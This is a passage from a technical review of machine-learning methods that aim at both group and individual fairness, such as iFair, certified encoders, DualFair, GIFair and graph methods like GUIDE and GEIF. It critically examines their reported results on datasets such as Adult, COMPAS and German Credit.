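| Adult | Zemel and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Adult | iFair | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
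| German Credit | Original data | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| German Credit | Zemel and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| German Credit | iFair | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

iFair had the smallest parity gap on all three datasets, without aiming for one. The encoder that does aim for parity had a larger gap than the original data on two of them. That comparison is less damning than it looks, because parity played no part in choosing the versions. Zemel and colleagues had picked theirs for a small gap and got one.

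iFair's small gaps also owe something to weak predictions. On Adult its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.65, while the older method stayed at 0.76. On German Credit, a lender who accepted everyone would be right about 67 percent of one group and 72 percent of the other, so an accuracy of 0.73 is hardly an achievement. When Lahoti and colleagues chose versions for consistency alone, both methods came within 0.02 of parity on every dataset, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.53. Those predictors had nearly become lotteries.

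Lahoti and colleagues offer another explanation for the smaller gaps: the codes carry less information about the group. A logistic regression guessed group membership much less accurately from iFair codes than from the original data with the sensitive columns removed. A stronger adversary might have guessed more accurately, as stronger adversaries did with the adversarial encoders. Lahoti and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit to groups depends on the base rates.

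### Ranking tests, and parity added afterwards

iFair can also serve vendors who rank people. The rival here was FA\*IR, which builds a ranking from the top and normally takes the best remaining candidate. When the share of protected candidates falls too low, it takes the best protected candidate instead.

Lahoti and colleagues ran 57 job searches on data from Xing. Ranking on the original data gave a consistency of 0.93, with protected candidates filling 32.5 percent of the top ten places. iFair raised consistency to 1.00, while the protected share fell slightly to 31.1 percent. At its strictest setting, FA\*IR raised the share to 48.6 percent but lowered consistency to 0.85. Both methods reduced ranking quality by about the same amount: average precision fell from 1.00 to 0.76 for iFair and 0.78 for FA\*IR. On Airbnb listings, where protected hosts already held 47 percent of the top places,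 iFair raised consistency from 0.72 to 0.80 and the protected share to 49 percent.

Lahoti and colleagues then applied FA\*IR to rankings based on iFair codes. They report that the combination reached whatever share of protected candidates they required while keeping the representation individually fair. The decisions can still be individually unfair, however. Suppose the bank has three loans and must give two of them to group B. It accepts the applicant at 0.8 from group A and those at 0.6 and 0.4 from group B. It refuses the applicant at 0.6 from group A, who has the same code as one successful applicant and a better score than another. The consistency scores for FA\*IR also depend partly on scores that the researchers had to interpolate for the candidates it promoted.

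### Linking people who are equally deserving

iFair compares people by their recorded attributes, which may themselves be unfair. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, give the example of American students who can afford to retake the SAT, a college admission test, and report only their best score. A poorer student with a somewhat lower score may deserve a place just as much. Similarly, successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. An expert may know this without being able to write down a distance that captures it.

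They therefore ask for something simpler, a graph that links people who deserve the same treatment. Judges can compare pairs of people or sort people into classes, in which case the graph links everyone in the same class. When people from different groups are hard to compare, judges can rank people within each group, and the graph links members of different groups who fall in the same quantile, such as the top tenth of each.

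The encoder multiplies each record by a matrix V, which gives the code z = Vᵀx. Training minimizes

(1 − γ) · Σᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² · Wᵢⱼ + γ · Σᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² · Fᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢⱼ is positive when the records of i and j are near neighbours, ignoring sensitive attributes, and zero otherwise. Fᵢⱼ is 1 when the graph links i and j, and 0 otherwise. A constraint on V stops the encoder from mapping everyone to the same point. The producer needs the graph only for training, so nobody has to judge the people who apply later.

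Linking people by their rank within their own group makes individual fairness and parity compatible. Among the six applicants, this links the applicant at 0.4 in group A to the one at 0.2 in group B, 0.6 to 0.4, and 0.8 to 0.6. If linked people share a code, there are three codes, each held by a third of group A and a third of group B, so every vendor satisfies parity. The same happens with larger groups, because a tenth of each group falls in each tenth of its own ranking.

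The agreement comes from replacing absolute similarity with relative similarity. The two applicants who scored 0.4 now have different codes, which is a failure by iFair's standard. An encoder that receives only the scores cannot give them different codes, because their inputs are identical. It also needs each applicant's group, or columns that reveal it.

The encoder also cannot satisfy both parts of its objective exactly without giving all six people the same code, which would return the bank to a lottery. Equal scores link the two applicants at 0.4 and the two at 0.6. These links and the links by rank form a chain through all six people, from 0.2 in group B to 0.8 in group A, and satisfying both parts exactly would require each person to share a code with the next. The weight γ determines which links the encoder breaks.

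### What the links achieved

Lahoti and colleagues tested the encoder on invented student data and two real datasets, and gave the competing methods the judgements as extra columns.

The invented students belonged to two equally able groups, one of which had inflated test scores. The graph came from a simulated judge who knew each student's standing within their own group. The new encoder predicted success better than the original data did, and both groups received favourable predictions at nearly the same rate. The test favoured the method, because the graph corrected exactly the distortion the researchers had built in. But it did show that a few links can be enough, since consistency with the graph was already 90 percent when only 0.17 percent of all possible pairs were linked.

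For the CRIME data, Lahoti and colleagues collected residents' ratings of safety for about 1,500 of roughly 2,000 US communities and built a graph linking those with the same rating. They concede that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhoods, which may bias the graph in favour of African-American ones. Only the new encoder improved consistency with the graph, but it lowered AUC and consistency between communities with similar records. It predicted nearly equal shares of the two groups' communities to be violent, and its error rates were also nearly equal across the groups, both among violent communities and among the rest.

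These last two results are hard to reconcile. In the data, 35 percent of mostly white communities are labeled violent, compared with 86 percent of the others. Suppose a predictor flags 80 percent of violent communities and 20 percent of the rest in both groups. It flags 41 percent of mostly white communities and 72 percent of the others, a gap of 0.31. The gaps in flagging rates and error rates can both be tiny only if the predictor barely distinguishes violent communities from peaceful ones. Lahoti and colleagues, who published the results as bar charts, say that AUC stayed high, so at least one of the equalities is probably looser than "nearly equal" suggests.

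On COMPAS they linked defendants by rank, using the commercial program's risk scores to rank African-American defendants and all others separately. This assumes that defendants with the same rank deserve the same treatment, whatever their true risk. The new encoder was no better than its competitors on AUC or on consistency with the graph, so it showed no improvement for individuals. But it had much smaller gaps between the groups, as the argument about shared codes predicts when defendants are linked this way.

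As Lahoti and colleagues raised γ on the two real datasets, overall AUC fell by a few percentage points but rose within the protected group. They expect the method to lose its advantage when judges disagree about who is equally deserving.

### A guarantee for each person

The consistency score is only an average. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymizing data affects fairness, also measures the largest change in a model's output relative to the change in its input. Recent work on individual fairness includes both new measures and training methods with provable guarantees, according to *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026).

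The certified encoder of Ruoss and colleagues belongs to this second line of work. A regulator first writes a rule for who is similar to whom. During training, the producer searches for similar people whose codes are too far apart and adjusts the encoder to bring those codes closer. To certify a person x with code z = f(x), the producer computes r, the largest difference in any one column between z and the code of anyone similar to x. The codes of everyone similar to x then lie in a box of radius r around z. The vendor finds the point in the box where another answer's score comes closest to exceeding the score of the answer at z. If the answer at z still scores highest there, it scores highest throughout the box, so everyone similar to x gets the same answer as x.

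The producer and the vendor both solve these problems exactly, using a linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The vendor needs only z and r, not the regulator's rule or the original record.

For example, let people count as similar if their credit scores differ by at most 0.05, and let the encoder halve each score. The applicant with a score of 0.4 has a code of 0.2, and similar people have codes between 0.175 and 0.225, so r is 0.025. If a bank accepts codes of 0.25 and above, it refuses everyone in that box, and the certificate holds. Someone with a score of 0.48 has a code of 0.24, and their box includes codes on both sides of the cut-off, so they get no certificate. Nor does anyone else whose code is less than 0.025 from the cut-off.

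The table gives the share of test subjects who received a certificate under one fairly demanding rule. The rule ignores sex, race or both, depending on the dataset, and allows small differences in numerical attributes, such as an age difference of about four years in the Adult dataset.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary encoder | Certified, trained encoder | Accuracy, ordinary encoder | Accuracy, trained encoder |
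|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| German Credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| LSAC | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

These figures are minimums, because the box also contains codes that belong to no similar person. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low rate on LSAC to the small weight they gave fairness on that dataset. The German Credit result is less impressive than it looks, because balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on good and bad risks, fell from 69.2 to 49.8 percent, and a lender who treats everyone the same scores 50. Most of the certificates apparently came from the encoder giving everyone similar codes.

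The main results don't report parity gaps, and a certificate doesn't imply a small one. On Adult, when the rule ignored only sex, every test subject received a certificate and accuracy stayed at 83.1 percent. Each certificate proves that changing only the person's recorded sex would not change the decision. Men and women could still have very different acceptance rates because their other attributes differ.

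Ruoss and colleagues also tried defining similarity by rank, so that a white and a non-white law student counted as similar if their grades put them at nearly the same rank within their own groups. Training raised the certified share from 56.5 to 76.9 percent, with accuracy unchanged at 84.2 percent. Such a rule should bring the groups' rates closer together, but the results include only accuracy and certificates, not those rates.

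### Certificates for images

A similarity rule based on columns doesn't work for photographs, because two pictures of the same face can differ in every pixel. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity with a normalizing flow, the kind of reversible network that Balunović and colleagues used to hide group membership. To find a direction a for an attribute such as pale skin, they average the network's codes for faces with the attribute and subtract the average for faces without it. The faces similar to one with code z are all those with codes z + t · a, for t between −ε and ε. The network can turn each of these codes back into a picture of the face with lighter or darker skin.

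Exact proofs are too slow for networks of this size, so both parties add random noise instead. The producer encodes many noisy versions of a face and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. A theorem then gives a radius within which the codes of all similar faces must lie. The vendor classifies many noisy versions of that centre and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins with a share p and the runner-up has a share q, no shift in the code smaller than

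(σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the winner. Here σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 2.5 and a vote of 90 to 10, the vendor's radius is about 3.2. If the producer's radius is smaller, all similar faces receive the same answer. Either radius can be wrong by bad luck in the sampling, and the settings in the experiments kept the combined risk to 1.1 percent.

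Peychev and colleagues tested the method, called LASSI, on celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether a person is smiling. With skin tone as the sensitive attribute, the certified share rose from 0.6 to 98.0 percent, and accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.9 percent. With skin tone, youth and blond hair combined, the certified share rose from 0 to 86.5 percent. On a racially balanced set of faces, where the task was to predict whether a person is under 30, it rose from 5.7 to 95.0 percent.

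The contrast makes the ordinary encoder look worse than it was. When the researchers compared each face with its lightest and darkest versions, the classifier gave all three the same answer in 78 percent of cases with the ordinary encoder and 99.6 percent with LASSI. Most of the jump from 0.6 percent therefore reflects how often the researchers could prove that treatment was consistent, rather than how often it was.

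The certificates also don't cover similar faces that the network fails to generate. To check this limitation, the researchers used computer-generated shapes, for which they had pictures of every true variation. The answer changed when the shape turned in 0.3 percent of tests, and the method had issued no certificate in any of them. The researchers could not run this check for people because the celebrity data contain no pictures of one person with different skin tones. They report no group gaps and state that the method does not guarantee group fairness.

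### Where similarity measures come from

All these methods take a similarity measure as given or build one from the data. In practice, the measure comes from an expert, people's judgements or statistics, and there is little evidence for any of these sources.

An advantage of an expert's rule is that everyone can read it. Under one rule that Ruoss and colleagues tried on the Adult dataset, two people under 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than about 2.6 years, and two people over 37 are similar if their ages differ by less than about 5.3 years. A court or a customer could dispute those numbers, but the experiments can't show that the numbers are right. Ruoss and colleagues warn that even a careful regulator may write biases into the rule without noticing.

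Human judgements have had more testing. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on a jury to rate the same 200 defendants' risk of reoffending on a five-point scale and to decide whether to grant each defendant bail. The jurors disagreed widely. Among the defendants each considered extremely likely to reoffend, one juror would have granted bail to 76.5 percent and another to none.

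The researchers then fitted distances that place defendants with similar ratings close together. On defendants held back for testing, these learned distances predicted the ratings only slightly better than the straight-line distance between records. The improvement was clearer when predicting which of two defendants was more like a third. But the study assumes that people with equal risk ratings are alike for fairness purposes. If jurors overestimate the risk of one group, the learned distances will contain the same error.

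People may find comparisons easier than ratings. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to approximate a distance between people by asking a limited number of questions of an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter mostly judges which of two people is more like a third, and gives an actual distance only a few times. Instead of using a distance, *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) lets people say that one person should be treated at least as well as another. A distance cannot express this because it is the same in both directions. For networks of connected people, *FairExpand* (2025) handles the common case in which only some of the pairs have been judged.

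Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only comparisons and allow for mistakes. In their model, the chance that a judge finds person i closer to k than to j is

exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k)))

so judges err most often when the two distances are nearly equal. The distance itself has the form d²(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀK(x − y), where the matrix K gives weights to the columns and to their combinations. K can also be written as AAᵀ, which makes d the straight-line distance between the codes Aᵀx and Aᵀy. Learning a similarity measure of this kind is therefore the same as learning a linear representation.

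Olson and colleagues proved that their estimate of K approaches the true one as the number of people grows. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated distance, and a fairness score computed with the true distance differed by less than one percent on all five datasets. However, these tests used no human answers. The researchers drew a true K at random and simulated hundreds of thousands of answers for a dataset of 120 people. Real judges would answer far fewer questions, and results from the jurors in the COMPAS study suggest that judges may not share a single K.

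The remaining option is to learn the measure from data, without human judgments about who deserves what. iFair does this when it fits its column weights, and *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) proposes learning the distance before training a fair model with it. Some researchers use the labels, counting people with the same outcome as similar. Lahoti and colleagues object that fairness is supposed to correct injustices that the data do not record, and that the labels may themselves be biased.

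The method used to compute the direction for a trait can also change the certified share. Peychev and colleagues repeated the smiling test with a different method for pale skin, which may pick up fewer traits that are merely correlated with it. The certified share for the ordinary encoder rose from 0.6 to 34 percent, with the same training procedure and photographs. Adding artificial variations of each face to the training data gave a share of 90 percent with the new direction, compared with 12 percent with the old one.

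## How do methods put both demands into one training objective?

Joint methods penalize unfairness to groups and to individuals while the encoder learns. Most of them minimize some version of

total loss = prediction loss + a · group loss + b · individual loss

where the producer chooses the weights a and b. Benítez-Peña and colleagues place nine of the sixteen works in their survey in this family. The 2013 objective of Zemel and colleagues has nearly the same shape, with reconstruction loss in place of the individual loss.

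### What the weights do

Increasing the group fairness weight a brings the groups closer together but can separate similar people, while increasing the individual fairness weight b makes predictions change more gradually between similar people but can preserve a gap between groups. If both weights are very large, prediction accuracy has little influence on training, and the encoder can satisfy both terms by giving everyone the same representation.

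Suppose the bank moves the six loan applicants' chances a fraction t of the way from their scores to the average by rank. The mean squared change is then 0.01t² and the parity gap is 0.2(1 − t). The two applicants at 0.4 end up 0.2t apart, as do the two at 0.6. If squared change serves as the prediction loss,

total loss = 0.01t² + 0.2a(1 − t) + 0.2bt

This is smallest at t = 10(a − b), or at the nearest end of the range if that value falls outside 0 to 1. With a = 0.05 and b = 0, the bank goes halfway. With both weights at 0.05, it stays at the original scores. Raising both weights by the same amount has no effect here. If the bank could choose any chances, two large weights would push it towards the group-blind rule, which satisfies both demands but predicts worse.

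A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Without the prediction loss, the formula above is a straight line in t, so the bank makes the full correction if a is larger than b and no correction if b is larger. No choice of weights makes the halfway point the only best choice.

It gets worse if the frontier bends the wrong way. Suppose the producer can train three encoders, with these losses:

| Encoder | Group loss | Individual loss | Weighted sum |
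|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | b |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6(a + b) |
| Third | 1 | 0 | a |

The second encoder is on the Pareto frontier because neither of the others beats it on both losses. But one of the others always has a lower weighted sum, because the smaller of a and b is at most 0.5(a + b). The producer could still find the second encoder by limiting one loss, for example by minimizing the individual loss among encoders with a group loss of at most 0.7. This problem does not arise when the losses are convex, meaning that the loss of a blend of two solutions is never higher than the same blend of their losses. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex.

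The individual loss also depends on who counts as similar. For group B's applicant at 0.4, a method based on nearest neighbours uses group A's applicant at 0.4 as the comparison. A method based on counterfactuals estimates what the person's score would have been in group A. If belonging to group B lowers scores by 0.2, the comparison is with group A's applicant at 0.6. A third kind of method compares people only within their own group. Averaging by rank fails the nearest-neighbour test and passes the other two, so two papers can both report joint fairness even though their methods solve different problems.

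### One distance for both demands

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, use a single fairness term and argue that it serves both demands. Their loss is

total loss = reconstruction loss + α · earth mover's distance between the groups' codes

The objective has no prediction term, so the producer does not need to know the task. The earth mover's distance is hard to compute directly, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic learns a function of the codes whose average differs as much as possible between the groups, while changing no faster than the Lipschitz condition allows. This estimate relies on the same duality that Dwork and colleagues used in their theorem. Training first improves the critic, then adjusts the encoder to reduce the difference the critic measures.

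If any vendor's rule is Lipschitz in the codes with constant K, two people's outcomes differ by at most K times the distance between their codes, and the parity gap is at most K times the earth mover's distance between the groups' codes.

The group guarantee follows from the theory, but the individual guarantee only restates the assumption that the vendor's rule is Lipschitz, and it measures similarity between codes rather than between people. Suppose the encoder leaves group A's scores alone and adds 0.2 to group B's, so that the two groups have the same distribution of codes. If a bank accepts each person with a probability equal to their code, its rule has K = 1 and no parity gap, so both guarantees hold. But two applicants who both scored 0.4, one from each group, have chances of 0.4 and 0.6. The loss does not rule out this encoder, and a decoder that knows the group column can reconstruct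 every score.

The group guarantee also has weak points. A vendor who uses a sharp cut-off has no finite K. Dividing every code by 100 also divides the distance by 100, but a vendor can still make the same decisions with a K 100 times larger. The critic in the experiments was linear, so it could detect only differences between the groups' average codes. In the earlier example of a group at 0.5 and a group split between 0.3 and 0.7, a linear critic would measure a distance of zero instead of 0.2.

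Feng and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German Credit and two datasets from PPDai, a Chinese lending platform, with gender as the sensitive attribute. One PPDai dataset covers 205,835 borrowers and the other 9,827 investors. The method's reconstruction error was 0.06 to 0.21, compared with 0.86 to 1.17 for Zemel and colleagues' method, so its codes kept far more information. Feng and colleagues report good parity and consistency on all four datasets, mostly in bar charts. On the borrower data, however, simply deleting the gender column gave equally fair predictions.

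Hiding race on Adult reduced classification performance more. A classifier trained on the original data gave the five racial groups average predicted chances of a high income between 0.153 and 0.261. With the new codes, the averages were all between 0.237 and 0.240, but the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found, fell from 0.64 to 0.42.

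Another test comes closer to measuring individual fairness. Feng and colleagues matched men in the Adult data with the most similar women and picked 1,399 pairs in which both had high incomes. They changed the women's labels to "low income" to simulate prejudiced records. A classifier trained on the learned representations still predicted a high income for 84.4 percent of these women, compared with 40.6 percent for one trained on the original data. On German Credit, with 93 pairs, the figures were 46.2 and 8.6 percent.

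This suggests that the codes helped women regain the treatment that similar men received. But Feng and colleagues tuned each classifier to correct as many of the changed labels as possible, and they don't say how many women with truly low incomes the classifiers also moved into the high-income group. An encoder that raised predictions for women in general would do well on this test even if it didn't distinguish between individual women.

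### Two adversaries

*Adversarial Learning of Group and Individual Fair Representations* (Liu and Wong, 2024) gives each demand its own adversary. Its method, GIFair, has an encoder, a classifier that predicts the label, and two adversary networks trained to detect unfairness in the encoder's codes.

- The group adversary gives each code a yes or no and tries to make the share of yeses differ as much as possible between the groups.
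- The individual adversary also gives each code a yes or no, but tries to give different answers to people who are near neighbours.

The group loss is the difference in shares that the first adversary achieves. The individual loss is 1 minus the consistency score yNN of the second adversary's outputs. GIFair finds the neighbours by straight-line distance between the original records, ignoring the sensitive attribute. Training updates each adversary to raise its own loss, then updates the encoder and classifier to lower the weighted total.

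Liu and Wong prove that if both adversaries are the best possible, no vendor's parity gap can exceed the first adversary's loss, and no vendor's consistency can fall below 1 minus the second adversary's loss. Unlike the guarantee of Feng and colleagues, theirs measures similarity between the original records and covers vendors who use sharp cut-offs.

But the second bound is usually weak. If everyone has a different code, a vendor who decides each code by coin toss would separate half of all neighbours on average. At least one fixed rule must therefore separate half or more, so the guaranteed consistency cannot exceed 0.5. A stronger guarantee requires many neighbours to share exactly the same code. In practice the individual adversary is a small network that cannot learn such irregular boundaries. Training against it probably makes the codes smoother, but the proof does not cover a vendor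 with a more flexible model.

The six applicants show how weakening one adversary can strengthen the other. If the codes are the scores, the best group adversary achieves a difference of 1/3. If each applicant has one neighbour, the best individual adversary also achieves 1/3, because it can separate the applicants at 0.2 and 0.8 from their neighbours but cannot separate applicants with equal scores. If the producer averages the scores by rank, the best group adversary's difference drops to zero. But an individual adversary that outputs yes only for the code 0.5 can now separate both pairs with equal scores, so the best individual adversary's difference rises to at least 2/3.

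#### Balancing the losses

In training, the individual loss was much smaller than the other two, so it received little attention. Liu and Wong's answer is to let the weights depend on the losses. Each loss L enters the total as

(1 − L)^γ · L

where γ sets the strength of the effect. They call this a focal loss, after a technique for detecting objects in images. With γ = 2, a group loss of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.49 and an individual loss of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.90.

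Oddly, this rule gives the least weight to the goal that is furthest from being met. It also works only if training treats the weights as fixed at each step. If training accounts for how they change, the expression falls as L rises above 1 / (1 + γ), so the encoder could lower its total loss by becoming less fair. With γ = 5, the highest value tested, this would happen for any L above 1/6.

#### What the tests found

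Liu and Wong compared methods on German Credit at an accuracy of about 0.76, with age as the sensitive attribute. The smallest parity gap among the older methods was 0.03, compared with 0.02 for GIFair and 0.01 for GIFair with the focal loss. The highest consistency among the older methods was 0.772, compared with 0.792 for GIFair with the focal loss. iFair also reached about 0.79, but its accuracy was below 0.74.

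These are small differences on a small dataset. The test set had 300 people, about 81 of them in the older group, so changing the decision for one older person moves the gap by about 0.012. Each result is an average over five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having so few people in the test set.

Removing either adversary made the corresponding kind of fairness worse. In a case study on COMPAS, Liu and Wong switched off the group term, and the classifier predicted that 47 percent of African-American defendants and 29 percent of other defendants would reoffend. With both terms on, the figures were 40 and 38 percent. They also compared pairs of defendants who differed only by one day in the time between arrest and screening. Without the individual term, the two defendants received different predictions in 14 of these pairs, compared with one pair when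 both terms were on.

Both terms therefore worked as designed, at least in this example. But pairs who differ by a single day are an easy case, and Liu and Wong don't say how many such pairs there were or how accurate the classifiers were.

### Counterfactual versions of a person

*DualFair* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a counterpart for each person in place of neighbours. A network generates a version of the person's record as it might look if they belonged to the other group. The encoder then learns to give both records similar representations.

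The generator is a variational autoencoder that rebuilds each record from hidden traits and the person's group. Adversarial training removes information about the group from the traits. To make a counterpart, the generator keeps the traits, switches the group and rebuilds the record. Another loss penalizes differences between the original record and the one produced by switching the group twice.

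DualFair then trains the encoder with three losses, none of which needs the labels:

1. The alignment loss is the distance between a person's code and the counterpart's code.
2. The distribution loss measures how far each group's codes are from the same bell-shaped distribution. If both groups match it, they match each other, and parity holds for every vendor.
3. The distillation loss keeps the codes informative. It replaces half of a person's non-sensitive attributes with someone else's and asks the network to predict the original code from the altered record.

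The training objective is the sum of these three losses, so the producer has no weights to choose. Fixing every weight at 1 is still a choice about priorities, because the relative scales of the losses then determine which matters most.

DualFair's counterpart for a person can differ from them in more than group membership. In one example from the Adult data, age and family relationship changed along with sex. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a simpler counterfactual, in which only the sensitive attribute changes. Equal treatment is then a special case of the Lipschitz condition. This does not hold for DualFair's counterparts, because the encoder must treat people with different records alike.

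This also makes the two demands easier to reconcile. When the record is a single score, the hidden trait has the same distribution in both groups. If a higher trait means a higher score in each group, switching the group pairs people of equal rank. Group B's applicant at 0.4 gets a counterpart at 0.6. Averaging by rank gives these two the same code and the groups the same distribution, so both losses can be low at once. But Group B's applicant is never compared with the other group's applicant who actually scored 0.4. Liu and Wong raise the related objection that counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee similar treatment for every pair of similar people.

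#### DualFair against a simpler method

Han and colleagues compared DualFair with six other fair encoders on six datasets. They ranked the methods on predictive performance, parity, equalized odds and the average difference between the predictions for a person and that person's counterpart. DualFair had the best average rank, 2.6, and the next best method had 3.9.

They also added the generated counterparts to the training data of an ordinary logistic regression. The table compares the two, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The last column shows the average difference from the counterpart.

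| Dataset | Method | AUC | Parity gap | Counterpart difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Regression with counterparts | 0.90 | 0.161 | 0.057 |
| Adult | DualFair | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| German Credit | Regression with counterparts | 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.142 |
| German Credit | DualFair | 0.73 | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| COMPAS | Regression with counterparts | 0.73 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| COMPAS | DualFair | 0.72 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
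| LSAC | Regression with counterparts | 0.85 | 0.062 | 0.033 |
| LSAC | DualFair | 0.78 | 0.053 | 0.036 |

On the individual measure, the simpler method was slightly better on all four datasets, and it usually predicted better too. DualFair's clear advantage was in parity on Adult. On LSAC, even its parity gap was a little larger than the 0.046 of a logistic regression trained on the original data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DualFair, because the regression was trained for a task known in advance and DualFair was not. But a producer who knows the task would have little reason to prefer DualFair for its treatment of individuals.

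Han and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on the Adult dataset. Without the alignment loss, the average difference between originals and their counterparts rose from 0.06 to 0.08, and the parity gap rose from 0.03 to 0.04. They call this a synergy between the two kinds of fairness. The changes are small, but it makes sense that both measures rose if the counterparts are roughly people of equal rank. For one person in the data, the predicted chance was 0.22 for the original and 0.24 for the counterpart with the alignment loss, and 0.24 and 0.45 without it.

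#### Other contrastive methods

DualFair is a contrastive method. Such methods learn codes by pulling chosen pairs of records together and usually pushing other records apart, so the choice of pairs determines what the encoder treats as similar. *FairContrast* (2025) applies contrastive learning to tabular data and chooses the pairs to reduce bias.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025) use contrastive learning to predict how students will do in online courses, aiming for both group and individual fairness. They trained on OULAD, a public dataset about students at Britain's Open University. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, the method combines a learned representation with a multi-part loss, and its code builds on a public program for supervised contrastive learning.

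Standard supervised contrastive learning pulls together people with the same label, so two students who passed would count as similar however different their records are. This is closer to equalized odds than to the Lipschitz condition, and it carries over any prejudice in the grades. The method is also expensive to train, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues note that this could put it out of reach for practitioners with limited budgets. That presumably includes many schools.

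### Equal individual fairness across groups in a network

Some data describe people and the connections between them, such as friendships or payments. These data form a graph, in which each person is a node and each connection is an edge. A graph neural network represents each person with a code called an embedding, which it computes by combining the person's own attributes with those of their neighbours in the graph.

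Researchers can read similarity from the edges, from the attributes or from both. *SaGIF* (2025) uses both and argues that earlier methods lacked a measure suited to graphs. Many of those methods follow InFoRM, which minimizes

Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of nodes i and j, and zᵢ and zⱼ are their embeddings. The more similar two people are, the more it costs to keep their embeddings apart. Lahoti and colleagues used the same kind of sum for their links between equally deserving people.

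Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GUIDE*, noticed that such a sum can be small overall while one group does much worse than another. They compute the average penalty for each group, counting pairs within the group and pairs that cross into other groups, and add a third term that makes these averages more equal:

total loss = prediction loss + α · individual loss + β · disparity in individual loss

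GUIDE takes the similarities as given and learns how much weight to give each similar person when computing someone's embedding. Song and colleagues tested it on credit, income and social-network data. They report more individual fairness and less disparity than earlier methods, with similar accuracy.

GUIDE's group term has little to do with parity. In the earlier example about loan advertisements, similar people always saw the same offer, so this term would be zero despite the parity gap of 0.8. Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), who use the same kind of group goal in *GRAPHGINI*, concede that an employer could hire all the men and none of the equally qualified women and still count as fair to groups, so only the individual term would penalize this outcome.

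#### Comparing ranks instead of distances

In *Individual Fairness with Group Constraints in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) keep GUIDE's three-part loss but change how it measures individual fairness. They describe two loan applicants who are equally similar to an approved applicant. The model's outputs for them are 20 and 30 away from its output for the approved applicant. Both distances are within a Lipschitz limit of 35, but the second applicant may land on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

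Their method, GEIF, compares rankings. For each person, it ranks the most similar others by the given similarity and again by the embeddings. The individual loss penalizes pairs whose order changes. The group loss is

(F_A / F_B − 1)² + (F_B / F_A − 1)²

where F_A and F_B are the average individual scores of the two groups. It is zero when the averages are equal.

Rankings avoid the need to choose a Lipschitz constant, but they don't measure how much outcomes differ. Two nearly identical people can receive very different outcomes without any change in the rankings, as long as everyone else's outcomes are even further from theirs.

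The table shows two scores between 0 and 1, the first for individual fairness and the second for how equal individual fairness is between the groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | GUIDE | GEIF without the group term | GEIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| German Credit | 0.42 / 0.37 | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.61 |
| Credit | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
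| Bail | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

The results in the column without the group term support the concern that motivated GUIDE, since improving individual fairness alone made the groups less equal than in an ordinary network on all four datasets. Adding the group term back made the groups more equal than in the ordinary network, while individual fairness worsened by only 0.02 and accuracy hardly changed.

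This compromise appears to sacrifice very little because the two terms are compatible, since both concern consistent treatment. Wang, Ulloa and colleagues consider the usual fairness measures unsuitable for their purpose and don't report parity gaps. They also compare the methods on the ranking scores that GEIF was built to improve, which favours GEIF over GUIDE.

#### Choosing the weights automatically

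Sirohi and colleagues object that GUIDE's users must set the weights by hand. Their own method uses GradNorm, a technique that adjusts the weights during training according to the size of each term's gradient. This saves users work and keeps one term from dominating training. But a bank using the method would still have to decide how much individual fairness to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

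One method measures individual fairness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, and gives more weight to differences between similar people. The coefficient has sharp corners that make it awkward to train on, so the method trains on InFoRM's sum instead. The 2024 version of the paper treats half of this sum as an upper bound on the coefficient, but it isn't one. Halving every embedding leaves the coefficient unchanged but cuts the sum to a quarter. For two fully similar people with embeddings of 0.1 and 0, the coefficient is 0.5 and the supposed bound is 0.01. Training on the sum may still help in practice, but it does not limit the coefficient.

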